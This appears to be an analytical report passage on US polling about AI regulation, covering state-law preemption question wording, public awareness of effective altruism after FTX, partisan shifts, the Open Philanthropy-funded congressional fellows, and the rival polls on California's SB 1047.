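Preemption is the best test of how much wording matters, because both sides have paid for polls on it. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and child welfare, has opposed preemption from the right and has also commissioned polls. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025), which the institute published in June, describes a YouGov survey about the ten-year ban. The institute commissioned another YouGov survey in November, when Republicans were thinking of adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, ran its own poll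 that month and reported the results in *National AI Toplines* (2025).

| Poll | What respondents had to judge | For federal control | For state laws | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A budget-bill provision to "preempt states from being able to regulate AI" for ten years (the sponsor's summary) | – | 59% | – |
| TechNet, Nov 2025 | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% | 29% | No such option |
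| Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | "States should not be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence", or the reverse | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies, Nov 2025 | Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block state regulation of AI | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| YouGov, Mar–Apr 2026 | "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | 31% | 40% | 30% |
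| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "States should not be allowed to regulate AI"; states may set their own rules; or states may regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation" | 16% | 20% outright, 50% until Congress acts | 14% |

The three polls from November 2025 put support for federal control at 71%, 35% and 19%. Nearly all of that difference must come from the questions and the samples.

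TechNet's question is the outlier because it never mentions blocking state laws. It asks respondents to choose between a national policy and "50 individual states", and leaves out that Congress has yet to pass such a policy and that state laws would lapse. Respondents could not choose both, although 73% of voters in the Common Sense Media poll wanted the states and the federal government to regulate AI. A person who wants a strong federal law, and wants states to be free to act in the meantime, would probably have picked the national policy and so appeared to support preemption. The framing of the choice mattered far more than the dozen mostly one-sided questions that followed, since the figure rose only from 71% to 75% when TechNet repeated the question at the end of the November survey.

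The Institute for Family Studies found little support for barring state AI laws partly because its question gave people a second reason to object. A voter might not mind preemption but dislike putting it in a military spending bill. Demand Progress also opposed the measure, but it asked only about the principle and found almost twice as much support, so a sponsor's wishes evidently don't always determine the result.

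YouGov's own 2026 question, which mentioned neither a particular bill nor a time limit, found no majority for or against blocking state laws. Only 13% strongly supported blocking them and 23% strongly opposed it, while the rest were unsure or had a mild preference. YouGov surveyed adult citizens, while the other polls surveyed voters, who tend to follow politics more closely and so have more opinions. That may explain some of the gap between YouGov's 40% opposition and the 59% that Echelon Insights found, though the ten-year term in the earlier question must also have increased opposition.

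In the AI Policy Institute's version, support for full preemption fell to 16% because the question included a compromise. Half of the respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, an option that is popular partly because each side can read it as agreement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds this group to the 20% who want states to set their own rules, and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But TechNet could just as fairly add it to the 16% and say that 66% want state regulation to stop either now or once Congress acts.

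It is doubtful that people want state laws to lapse at that point. Demand Progress asked about the same situation and found that 56% would let states add their own rules even if Congress passed a minimum standard, while 31% would not. The word "minimum" suggests that states can add to the standard, just as "until" suggests that state laws will end. Few voters can have firm views on how federal and state law should relate if such a small change in wording reverses the answer.

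Party labels also had a large effect. When Demand Progress asked about preemption in principle without naming the parties, Republicans favoured allowing state laws by 47% to 41%. A later question in the same survey explained that Republicans wanted preemption in the defence bill and Democrats did not, and summarised each party's case. Republicans then sided with their own party by 44% to 32%. The comparison is imperfect because the second question was also about the defence bill, but it suggests Republican opposition to preemption could weaken once the issue becomes partisan.

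Most people like the idea of a national standard, but in every poll that spelled out a bar on state laws, only a minority supported preemption. Whether a majority opposes it depends on how the question is worded.

### What happens when there is another option

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey also shows how much support for a policy depends on the alternative. In one question, respondents chose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. Another question used the same wording for the ban, but the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems would have to meet safety standards. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the regulated data centres. The shift was about as large among Republicans (49% to 29%) as among Democrats (63% to 44%).

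The institute concludes that voters mainly oppose data centres without rules. But the regulated option also included "job protections such as worker retraining", so some people may have cared more about jobs than about AI safety. Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026), written for the clean-energy campaign Climate Power, reports that voters were hesitant about local data centres in general but receptive if wind and solar supplied the electricity. Perhaps almost any attractive condition would reduce opposition. The memo calls voters' views "deeply fluid", and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives some support for this, since 30% chose a neutral option on local data centres in its spring survey.

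Support for halting AI development changes even more with the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of a thousand voters, 63% preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation at all. When the alternative was mandatory safeguards, only 21% preferred the same ban and 66% preferred the safeguards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully cite a majority from the same survey.

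Support for the ban had grown, however. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a January 2025 survey by the same institute in which 48% preferred a ban to no regulation. The share choosing no regulation was 18% then and 17% in 2026, so the new support seems to have come from people who had previously been unsure. The samples differed slightly, since the later survey polled likely voters.

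### Some rules, but which ones?

Most people prefer some regulation to none, however the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's surveys, 7% chose no regulation over mandatory safeguards in January 2025, and 8% did in June 2026. The earlier safeguards were much stricter, requiring a government board to approve each advanced model before release, but 73% still chose them, compared with 78% for the later version. Surveys by sponsors with other interests also find few people who want nothing done. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let respondents select any number of policies from a list, and 8.7% chose doing nothing. TechNet's preferred outcome, a national standard, is also regulation, at least in name.

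A general preference for regulation does not explain the support for regulating AI. Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate business too much or too little, and they split almost evenly, 45% to 44%. On AI, 68% worried more about too little regulation and 21% about too much. The contrast is sharpest among Republicans, 61% of whom worried more about too much regulation of business, while 62% worried more about too little regulation of AI.

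Agreement on a particular rule is much harder to find. Only 39.9% of respondents chose the most popular idea on Verasight's list, a tax on AI that would pay a dividend to the public. People choose fewer items from a list than they would support if asked about each one separately, which is one reason the Maryland survey's figures are so much higher. Even so, the list is a better guide to what people would ask for without first hearing an argument. The AI Policy Institute found majorities on all eight of its questions about federal oversight, ranging from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for preferring safeguards to no regulation. The institute acknowledges on its website that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

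Lundgren and Tallberg measured these priorities indirectly, through an experiment. In December 2025 they showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features and counted which proposals won to estimate how much each feature mattered. This design leaves little room for agreement bias because there is no statement to agree with.

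In the experiment, proposals that promoted safety were chosen more often than those that promoted innovation, by 12 percentage points. This was about four times the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules. The 12-point gap isn't directly comparable to Gallup's 80% to 9%, because Gallup counted the people who put rules first when nothing else was at stake, whereas the experiment estimated the average effect of one feature while two others also varied. Both found that people favored safety, and Americans in the experiment were among those who favored it most strongly.

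On a seven-point scale, the respondents rated even the less popular types of proposal above the midpoint on average. They preferred some forms of regulation to others but would have accepted most.

Respondents' preferences about who should be in charge were weaker. Americans favoured government over companies in the experiment, but people across the seven countries had no clear preference when asked about AI in the workplace. Direct questions have produced conflicting results. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, 62% wanted government-led safety standards and 24% wanted company-led ones. When Gallup let people pick more than one answer, support was almost equal, with 54% wanting the government to make rules for companies and 53% wanting companies to agree on shared rules. For testing AI systems before release, 72% trusted independent experts and 48% trusted the government.

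Public support for international rules is also unclear. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no significant preference between national and international regulation, but 55% told the AI Policy Institute that they supported working with other countries on shared safety standards.

Opinions about who should regulate may also depend on who holds office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. A majority that wants rules could therefore still disagree about whether the administration in office should regulate AI.

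## Whether the public noticed the damage

Americans became more supportive of regulating AI during the same years that the AI safety movement was losing allies in Washington and Silicon Valley. Most voters probably never connected the scandals to AI, because they had never heard of effective altruism. They may instead have weighed the scandals and decided that they had no bearing on AI.

Surveys of EA awareness help show whether the scandals affected voters directly, and changes in the gap between Republicans and Democrats help show whether politicians influenced voters.

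### How many Americans have heard of effective altruism

A week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, YouGov asked 1,000 adults whether they were familiar with effective altruism, and 28% said yes (*Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth*, 2022). YouGov seems to have asked the same question in October 2023, as Sam Bankman-Fried's trial began, and 22% said yes. If these answers were accurate, more than fifty million Americans would have known about a movement whose founders are obscure even to most people who follow the news.

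Rethink Priorities has shown why such figures are far too high. Its surveys give people a list of terms and ask which ones they have heard of. The researchers made up one of the terms, "Globally neutral advocacy", and in 2024 about 8% of adults claimed to have heard of it. People don't like to look ignorant, and anyone who knows the words "effective" and "altruism" can easily believe they have heard the phrase before.

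So the researchers ask for more than a tick. People who select effective altruism say how well they understand it, and those who claim at least a basic understanding explain it in their own words. The researchers then sort the explanations by two standards:

- **Stringent:** the answer clearly refers to a core idea of EA, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement.
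- **Permissive:** the answer at least hints at those ideas. The permissive total includes everyone who met the stringent standard.

Definitions copied from the internet don't count. A mistaken answer can still pass, because the aim is only to find out whether someone has come across EA.

Most claims to have heard of EA fail these checks. In the same month as YouGov's 22% result, Rethink Priorities estimated that 16% of adults would say they had heard of it, but only 3% would meet the permissive standard and about 1% the stringent one. Its larger Pulse surveys since then have produced slightly lower figures.

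| Survey | Adults surveyed | Claimed to know EA | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 (before FTX's collapse) | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, November 2022 | 1,000 | 28% | – | – |
| YouGov, October 2023 | 1,000 | 22% | – | – |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | about 1,300, half of them asked in this format | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
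| Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | 1% or less |

Better survey checks could explain much of the table's apparent fall in Americans' awareness of EA after its worst scandal. In the 2022 survey, about 10% of people who met the stringent standard said they had also heard of "gastronomic realism", a term hardly anyone knows, compared with 3% of the whole sample. Some had probably looked up effective altruism before explaining it, and Rethink Priorities later added safeguards against this. The surveys do rule out a large increase in awareness, so two years of headlines about Bankman-Fried did not make EA widely known.

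The fraud was much better known. In November 2022, 59% of YouGov's respondents had heard at least a little about FTX's bankruptcy, and a year later 52% had heard about the trial. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 20% still claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX. William MacAskill, who co-founded EA's first organisation, was recognised about as often as a made-up name. Many Americans therefore knew about the scandal without knowing that it involved EA, let alone that people in EA had views on AI.

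These figures limit how much support for AI rules the movement could have lost among people who knew about EA. If 3% of adults had heard of it, all of them supported regulation, and all of them changed their minds because of FTX, support would have dropped by 3 points, at a time when YouGov recorded a 14-point rise. A more realistic guess is that 2% had heard of EA and a quarter of those disliked it. Even if all of those who disliked it had turned against AI rules, support would have dropped by half a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

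The calculation only covers damage connected with EA's name. Someone who has never heard of effective altruism might still vaguely remember that "AI doomers" tried to remove Sam Altman, and think less of AI regulation as a result. Pulse did not ask about the AI safety movement itself. But only about 16% of adults said they recognised Altman's name in the summer of 2024, less than a year after OpenAI's board dismissed him, so few people can have remembered the board's motives.

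People who know about EA tend to be aged 25 to 45, with high incomes and advanced degrees, and men are two to three times as likely as women to know about it. *Pulse 2024*, Rethink Priorities' summary for EA's online forum, suggests that awareness at elite American universities could average more than 10%. Congressional aides, technology executives and national journalists disproportionately attended such universities. A scandal could therefore be common knowledge among the people who draft AI bills even if the public barely noticed it.

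### What people who know about EA think of it

Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* (2024) found that most people who had heard of EA liked it. Views were 70% positive and 22% negative among people who met the permissive standard for having heard of EA, and 51% positive and 38% negative among those who met the stringent one. A reader of the forum summary asked why the researchers hadn't pointed out that people seem to like EA less the more they know about it.

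The researchers replied that the numbers were too small to show this. Only 39 people met the stringent standard and another 34 met just the permissive one, so one person could change the stringent result by more than two points. The sorting also put critics in the stringent group, because anyone who mentioned FTX in their explanation automatically qualified. In the 2025 survey, 65% to 70% were positive and 20% to 28% were negative, with no reliable change from the year before.

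For everyone else, Rethink Priorities described EA in a few sentences and asked for a reaction. In 2024, 64% were positive and 9% negative. In 2025, 57% were positive and 7% negative, with more people neutral. YouGov used a shorter definition and found 61% approval in November 2022 and 67% in October 2023, so the idea was, if anything, slightly more popular after a year of bad publicity. But both descriptions were flattering, and few people will object to using evidence to do more good. The surveys measured how people felt about EA's stated ideals rather than how they would feel about the movement after learning its history.

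Rethink Priorities has run surveys jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, studies EA's members, and publishes its findings on the movement's forum partly to help with recruitment. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the favourability results, which depend on how the researchers describe EA. They are less of a reason to doubt the awareness results, because a movement that wants to grow gains nothing by finding that 99% of the country has never heard of it.

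### The dispute over FTX

In June 2023 Ben West, then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, posted an introduction to a collection of survey results on EA's forum. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* concluded that the collapse "hasn't, overall, impacted sentiments toward EA very much".

Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. The post reporting the results originally gave the number as 18 (7.7%), which some discussions still use, but five of those students had not encountered EA. In surveys of the general public, about 1% of the people who knew about EA mentioned FTX.

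Critics on the forum thought these results understated the problem. One in eighteen of the 233 respondents who knew about EA mentioned the scandal unprompted, which is not a trivial share, and with a sample that size the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The questions were also badly suited to detecting a loss of respect. A student who heard about EA from a friend in 2021, and was disgusted by it in November 2022, could truthfully answer both questions without mentioning FTX. One critic suggested asking people directly whether they had concerns about EA, and expected more damage once Bankman-Fried's trial brought more publicity.

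Later surveys gave the critics some support. In 2024, nine of the 73 people who met either standard (about 12%) mentioned FTX when explaining what EA was. All nine had a negative view of EA, and they made up more than half of the people who did. In 2025, among people who met the stringent standard, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. The gap was unlikely to be due to chance, but FTX may not have caused it. People who follow financial scandals could be harder to impress in general, and Rethink Priorities notes that some may have disliked EA already and found FTX a convenient example.

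The strongest evidence of harm comes from what people did. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, collected the movement's own statistics and found a sharp change in late 2022. EA's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. New pledges to give away a tenth of one's income fell by around 70%. Members also became less satisfied with EA. Of 951 who rated their satisfaction before and after FTX's collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one.

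Distaste is only one possible cause of these declines. FTX's charitable foundation had been expected to become one of EA's biggest funders, and its closure left less money for recruitment. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had also brought publicity in the summer of 2022 that was bound to fade. AnonymousEAForumAccount did not try to separate these causes and accepted that surveys of the general public had found little effect because so few people knew about EA.

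The two sides were mostly describing different people. Only a tiny share of the country linked EA to FTX unprompted, though that is a minimum for how many people associate the two. Pledges and subscriptions show that people close to the movement pulled back. The harm was greatest among members, noticeable among outsiders who had heard of both EA and FTX, and too small to measure in the population as a whole.

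### Whether politicians passed their distaste on to voters

Voters who have never heard of EA could still have turned against AI rules if politicians they trust did so first. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of this process. Zaller argues that most people have no settled opinion on most policies. They hear arguments from politicians and the news, and the more closely they follow politics, the more they hear. They tend to reject arguments they recognise as coming from the other side. When a pollster asks a question, they answer with whatever considerations come to mind first.

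Zaller's theory predicts that opinion among voters of both parties will shift in the same direction while their leaders agree. Once the leaders divide, the voters who pay the most attention to politics should divide too, while those who ignore it hardly change. From 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. If voters were hearing about this, the theory predicts that Republican support for AI rules would have fallen, starting with the Republicans who follow politics most closely.

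Before then, Republicans seem to have been growing more supportive of regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that the share of Republican local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. In the summer of 2025, half a year after Trump returned to office, the University of Maryland's survey of voters still found Republicans slightly more supportive than Democrats of government tests for AI.

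The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) does show a party gap. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be a sign that Republicans were following their leaders. But respondents were also judging the government of the day. A Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to criticise a Republican president for not making them, and a Democrat has the opposite incentive. In the Maryland survey, respondents judged particular policies rather than the president's record, which may be why the party gap was so much smaller.

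Most Republicans still said "too little", even though their party controlled the White House and Congress and the president had signed an order against state AI laws only two months earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest of the eight. AI regulation also had the highest share of people (24%) who thought the two would have done about the same. Many voters apparently did not yet know where each party stood on the issue.

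Trust in government shifted much more clearly. Pew Research Center asked people in 2024 and February 2026 how confident they were that the government could regulate AI effectively and that companies could develop it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
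| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change of president is the most likely explanation. Republicans trust a government run by Republicans more than one run by Democrats, whatever it does about AI. Doubt about companies moved in the same direction, perhaps because many voters had come to see the AI industry and the administration as allies. Neither question measures whether people want rules. A Democrat who has lost confidence in federal regulators may want stricter laws than before, or may prefer to leave regulation to the states.

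Worry about AI did not divide along party lines either. According to Tech Brew (2025), Democrats had been more enthusiastic than Republicans in earlier years of Pew's polling. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that by June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. If Republican voters had been taking their view of AI from the White House, which energetically promoted the technology, their concern should have been falling behind that of Democrats.

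The best evidence on timing comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), a continuously updated survey that has questioned 11 Americans every day since April 2024. People rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Average Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed ahead through May 2026. The change came after Trump won the election but before he took office, too early to be a response to the new administration's actions on AI. Jones suggests that people are more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge.

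This process differs from the one Zaller described because it can happen without voters hearing any argument about AI. Both may be happening at once. Jones's respondents are also volunteers from an online panel. A person can also support both AI development and AI regulation. Average support for development fell over the period from 0.99 to 0.46 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the administration's enthusiasm evidently did not persuade the public as a whole.

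EA's ideals became somewhat less popular with Republicans. After reading Rethink Priorities' description of the movement, the share with a positive view fell from 59% in 2024 to 50% in early 2025 among Republicans, and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. These respondents had not previously heard of EA, so FTX is an unlikely cause. The description mentions charities that work on global poverty, and some Republicans may have been influenced by the administration's dismantling of the main US foreign aid agency, which was under way during the second survey.

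The evidence so far does not show that Republican voters stopped supporting AI rules because their leaders did. One reason may be that the leaders were themselves divided, as the Senate showed in July 2025 when it voted to remove the moratorium on state laws. On Zaller's account, voters' opinions change little when their own side sends conflicting messages or none. Republicans do seem willing to follow a clear message, since their answers changed after Demand Progress told them where each party stood on blocking state AI laws.

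### Would people have cared if they had noticed?

The public seems not to have noticed the damage to EA until at least spring 2025. At least half the country had heard about FTX, but hardly anyone could explain what EA was, and even fewer connected the two. The last Pulse survey with published results ended in April 2025, so it is unknown whether this remained true in 2026, as administration officials attacked EA by name.

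More people might have cared if they had known about the connection between EA and FTX. The few who did know about both thought worse of EA, and everyone who brought up FTX in 2024 was negative. The movement's reputation with the general public may have survived mainly because so few people had an opinion to change. If so, it could still suffer once voters hear about the connection from politicians or campaign adverts.

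Thinking badly of EA also doesn't imply opposing AI regulation. Pulse 2024 asked the same people about FTX and AI, so its data could help test whether one leads to the other. Around 900 of them claimed to have heard of FTX, enough to compare their views on AI with everyone else's. The report doesn't make that comparison, though it breaks down views on AI by race and sex. It does show that the safety movement's central argument was popular. Of three positions on AI, people agreed most with the view that advanced AI is a serious danger requiring research, regulation or even a pause, and Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk as about equally important.

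An experiment could settle the matter by showing everyone the same proposal, such as mandatory safety tests, and telling randomly chosen groups that it came from effective altruists, an AI company or a safety organisation, while another group saw no name. Because the groups would be random, any sizeable difference in support would be the effect of the name. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The closest is by Lundgren and Tallberg, who varied whether governments or technology companies would have authority over AI, but not who proposed the rules.

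Nobody can therefore say how many points of support a bill would lose from the EA label, whether it would lose more among Republicans, or whether an AI company's endorsement would hurt it more. A senator who avoided EA-linked advocates for fear of the voters was guessing how voters would react. It was more reasonable to worry about colleagues, donors and reporters, since they were the people who had heard of EA.

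## How the damage worked among officials, companies and donors

An attack on a group's reputation can defeat a bill even if no one rebuts the arguments for it. Opponents label the bill as the work of a group that the audience already distrusts, then use a story about the group's funders to suggest a hidden motive. Potential allies see that being associated with the group could hurt them, so they stay away. An official can then dismiss the bill as the group's project without discussing, for example, whether companies should test their models.

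There are many public examples from 2023 to 2025 of opponents labeling the AI safety movement and telling stories about its funding. There is much less evidence that this led allies to withdraw or officials to change their minds.

### The money behind the congressional fellows

On 13 October 2023, while Sam Bankman-Fried was on trial, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed that Open Philanthropy, the EA-linked funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This was legal, since federal law lets charities pay for temporary fellows. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created.

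Horizon fellows worked for all three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, though at least one of the fellows worked mainly on biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to the think tank RAND, and two earlier grants totalling $97 million to a Georgetown University centre that advises Washington on technology.

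David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the lack of disclosure and thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or the AI companies. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board. Fellows could end up writing rules for a company their benefactor had a stake in. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the few companies able to get a licence.

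Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active part in choosing or placing fellows. It also said that rules for the most advanced models would cost rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic the most. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both pointed out that other charities also pay for congressional fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic back into charitable work.

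The complaint about disclosure is the strongest. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued a range of views. Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer contained that wording. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing proposal, said that about 40 congressional staff already had it, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the draft was not final. Voters have a right to know who pays the people drafting their laws, whatever the payer's motives. But Politico did not identify a senator who had changed position because of a fellow, and the source of a proposal's funding doesn't show whether the proposal is good.

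The story became more sinister in the retelling. Four days later Lazzaro (2023) summarised it in Fortune's AI newsletter as the story of an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington", though Horizon had listed many of the placements on its own website, which was one of Politico's sources. Later versions focused on the amount of money. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report by the Bull Moose Project, a campaign group. The report put the spending of a "doomer" network around Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) at $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so a total that large may include money unrelated to AI.

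### "Doomers" and other labels

Within days of Politico's story, the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which included a list of enemy ideas. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which begins with "existential risk", the safety movement's term for threats to human survival. Andreessen also called impeding the development of AI "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*.

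The list also included sustainability, tech ethics, social responsibility and risk management, most of which have little to do with EA. Andreessen seems to have objected to almost any restraint on technology, and would probably have opposed safety rules even if FTX had not failed. An encyclopedia entry on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* attributes Andreessen's break with the Biden administration to antitrust action, a proposed tax on billionaires and tighter regulation of cryptocurrency, in which Andreessen's firm had invested heavily. It also mentions the extra scrutiny of technology companies after Bankman-Fried's fraud. FTX may therefore have made an important investor more opposed to regulation, but by bringing more scrutiny from regulators rather than by discrediting EA's ideas.

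A month later, the crisis at OpenAI gave opponents of safety rules a second scandal to cite, and they soon began using the EA label as a criticism in itself. In July 2024 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of EA-linked supporters of California's SB 1047 with "EA just doing EA things". *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described this as a dismissive swipe. Tan's post contained no argument about the bill, but the link to EA was enough to count against it with readers who already disliked EA.

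Critics also attacked individuals. Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics called them a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. The blog post is based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters.

The best-known attack came from David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI, who on 14 October 2025 accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company engages in regulatory capture when it bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting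 start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the charge was convenient for people who wanted to speed AI up, and judged that Clark and Dario Amodei sincerely believed what they said. But sincere people can profit from the rules they propose, so it is more useful to look at what Anthropic asked for. In 2024 it lobbied to weaken SB 1047 so that the state would mostly act after a catastrophe rather than before. This doesn't fit well with a plan to crush smaller rivals with heavy regulation, but Anthropic may still have wanted rules that suited it.

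Allies keeping their distance are harder to document, because people rarely announce it. At least one EA organiser has reported that friendly organisations did not want to be publicly associated with the movement, but declined to name them. Anthropic responded to Sacks by stressing its common ground with the administration. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the White House in many areas.

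The behaviour of officials like Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, could reveal reputational damage. In 2023 Lieu was "freaked out" by advanced AI and wanted regulation. A year later, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that he was unconvinced Congress needed to crack down. In between, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch had joined a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign. Lieu's stated reason was that nobody had specified the harm a law would prevent. This may have been a polite excuse, but he was objecting to the case for regulation, not to the people making it.

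### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 is the best test of whether reputation mattered, because an EA-funded group helped write the bill and most of the important opponents put their reasons in writing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that it regulated how companies developed AI models, whereas other state bills dealt with particular harms such as discrimination or misinformation.

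The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- test each model for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid;
- take reasonable steps to reduce any such danger they found;
- be able to shut down any model still in their possession;
- send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could take them to court.

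California's AI safety bill set the threshold for catastrophic harm at mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster for researchers. It did not require a licence. An earlier version would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which alarmed many start-up founders.

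The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, the youth movement Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group with no particular connection to EA that contributed the computing cluster. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile account, says the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and drafted the bill "in all but name". The EA label was therefore partly accurate. The legislature still passed the bill in August 2024, more than a month after Tan's post, by about three to one in both houses.

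### The rival polls

Both sides commissioned polls, and support ranged from 28% to 80%.

| Poll (2024) | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July, California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August, 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency, fines on "small startup companies" and the loss of jobs and investment | 28% | 46% |
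| AIPI with Dean Ball, September, 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main requirements, with arguments for and against | 62% | 25% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September, 1,136 registered voters nationwide | A choice between signing the bill and rejecting it | 80% | 20% |

The Bold Decision poll is the outlier. Rosenblatt (2024) published the full wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* but did not name the client. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the results. Respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state, and then that the bill would make small start-ups "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" for failing to obey "state bureaucrats". The question did not mention the safety tests or the $100 million threshold, and included no argument in favour of the bill. Even after reading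 this, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill.

The highest figure, 80%, probably also overstates support. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) promoted a national survey, although the decision whether to sign the bill belonged to California's governor. In YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), the answers "sign" and "reject" add up to 100%, so respondents could not say they were unsure.

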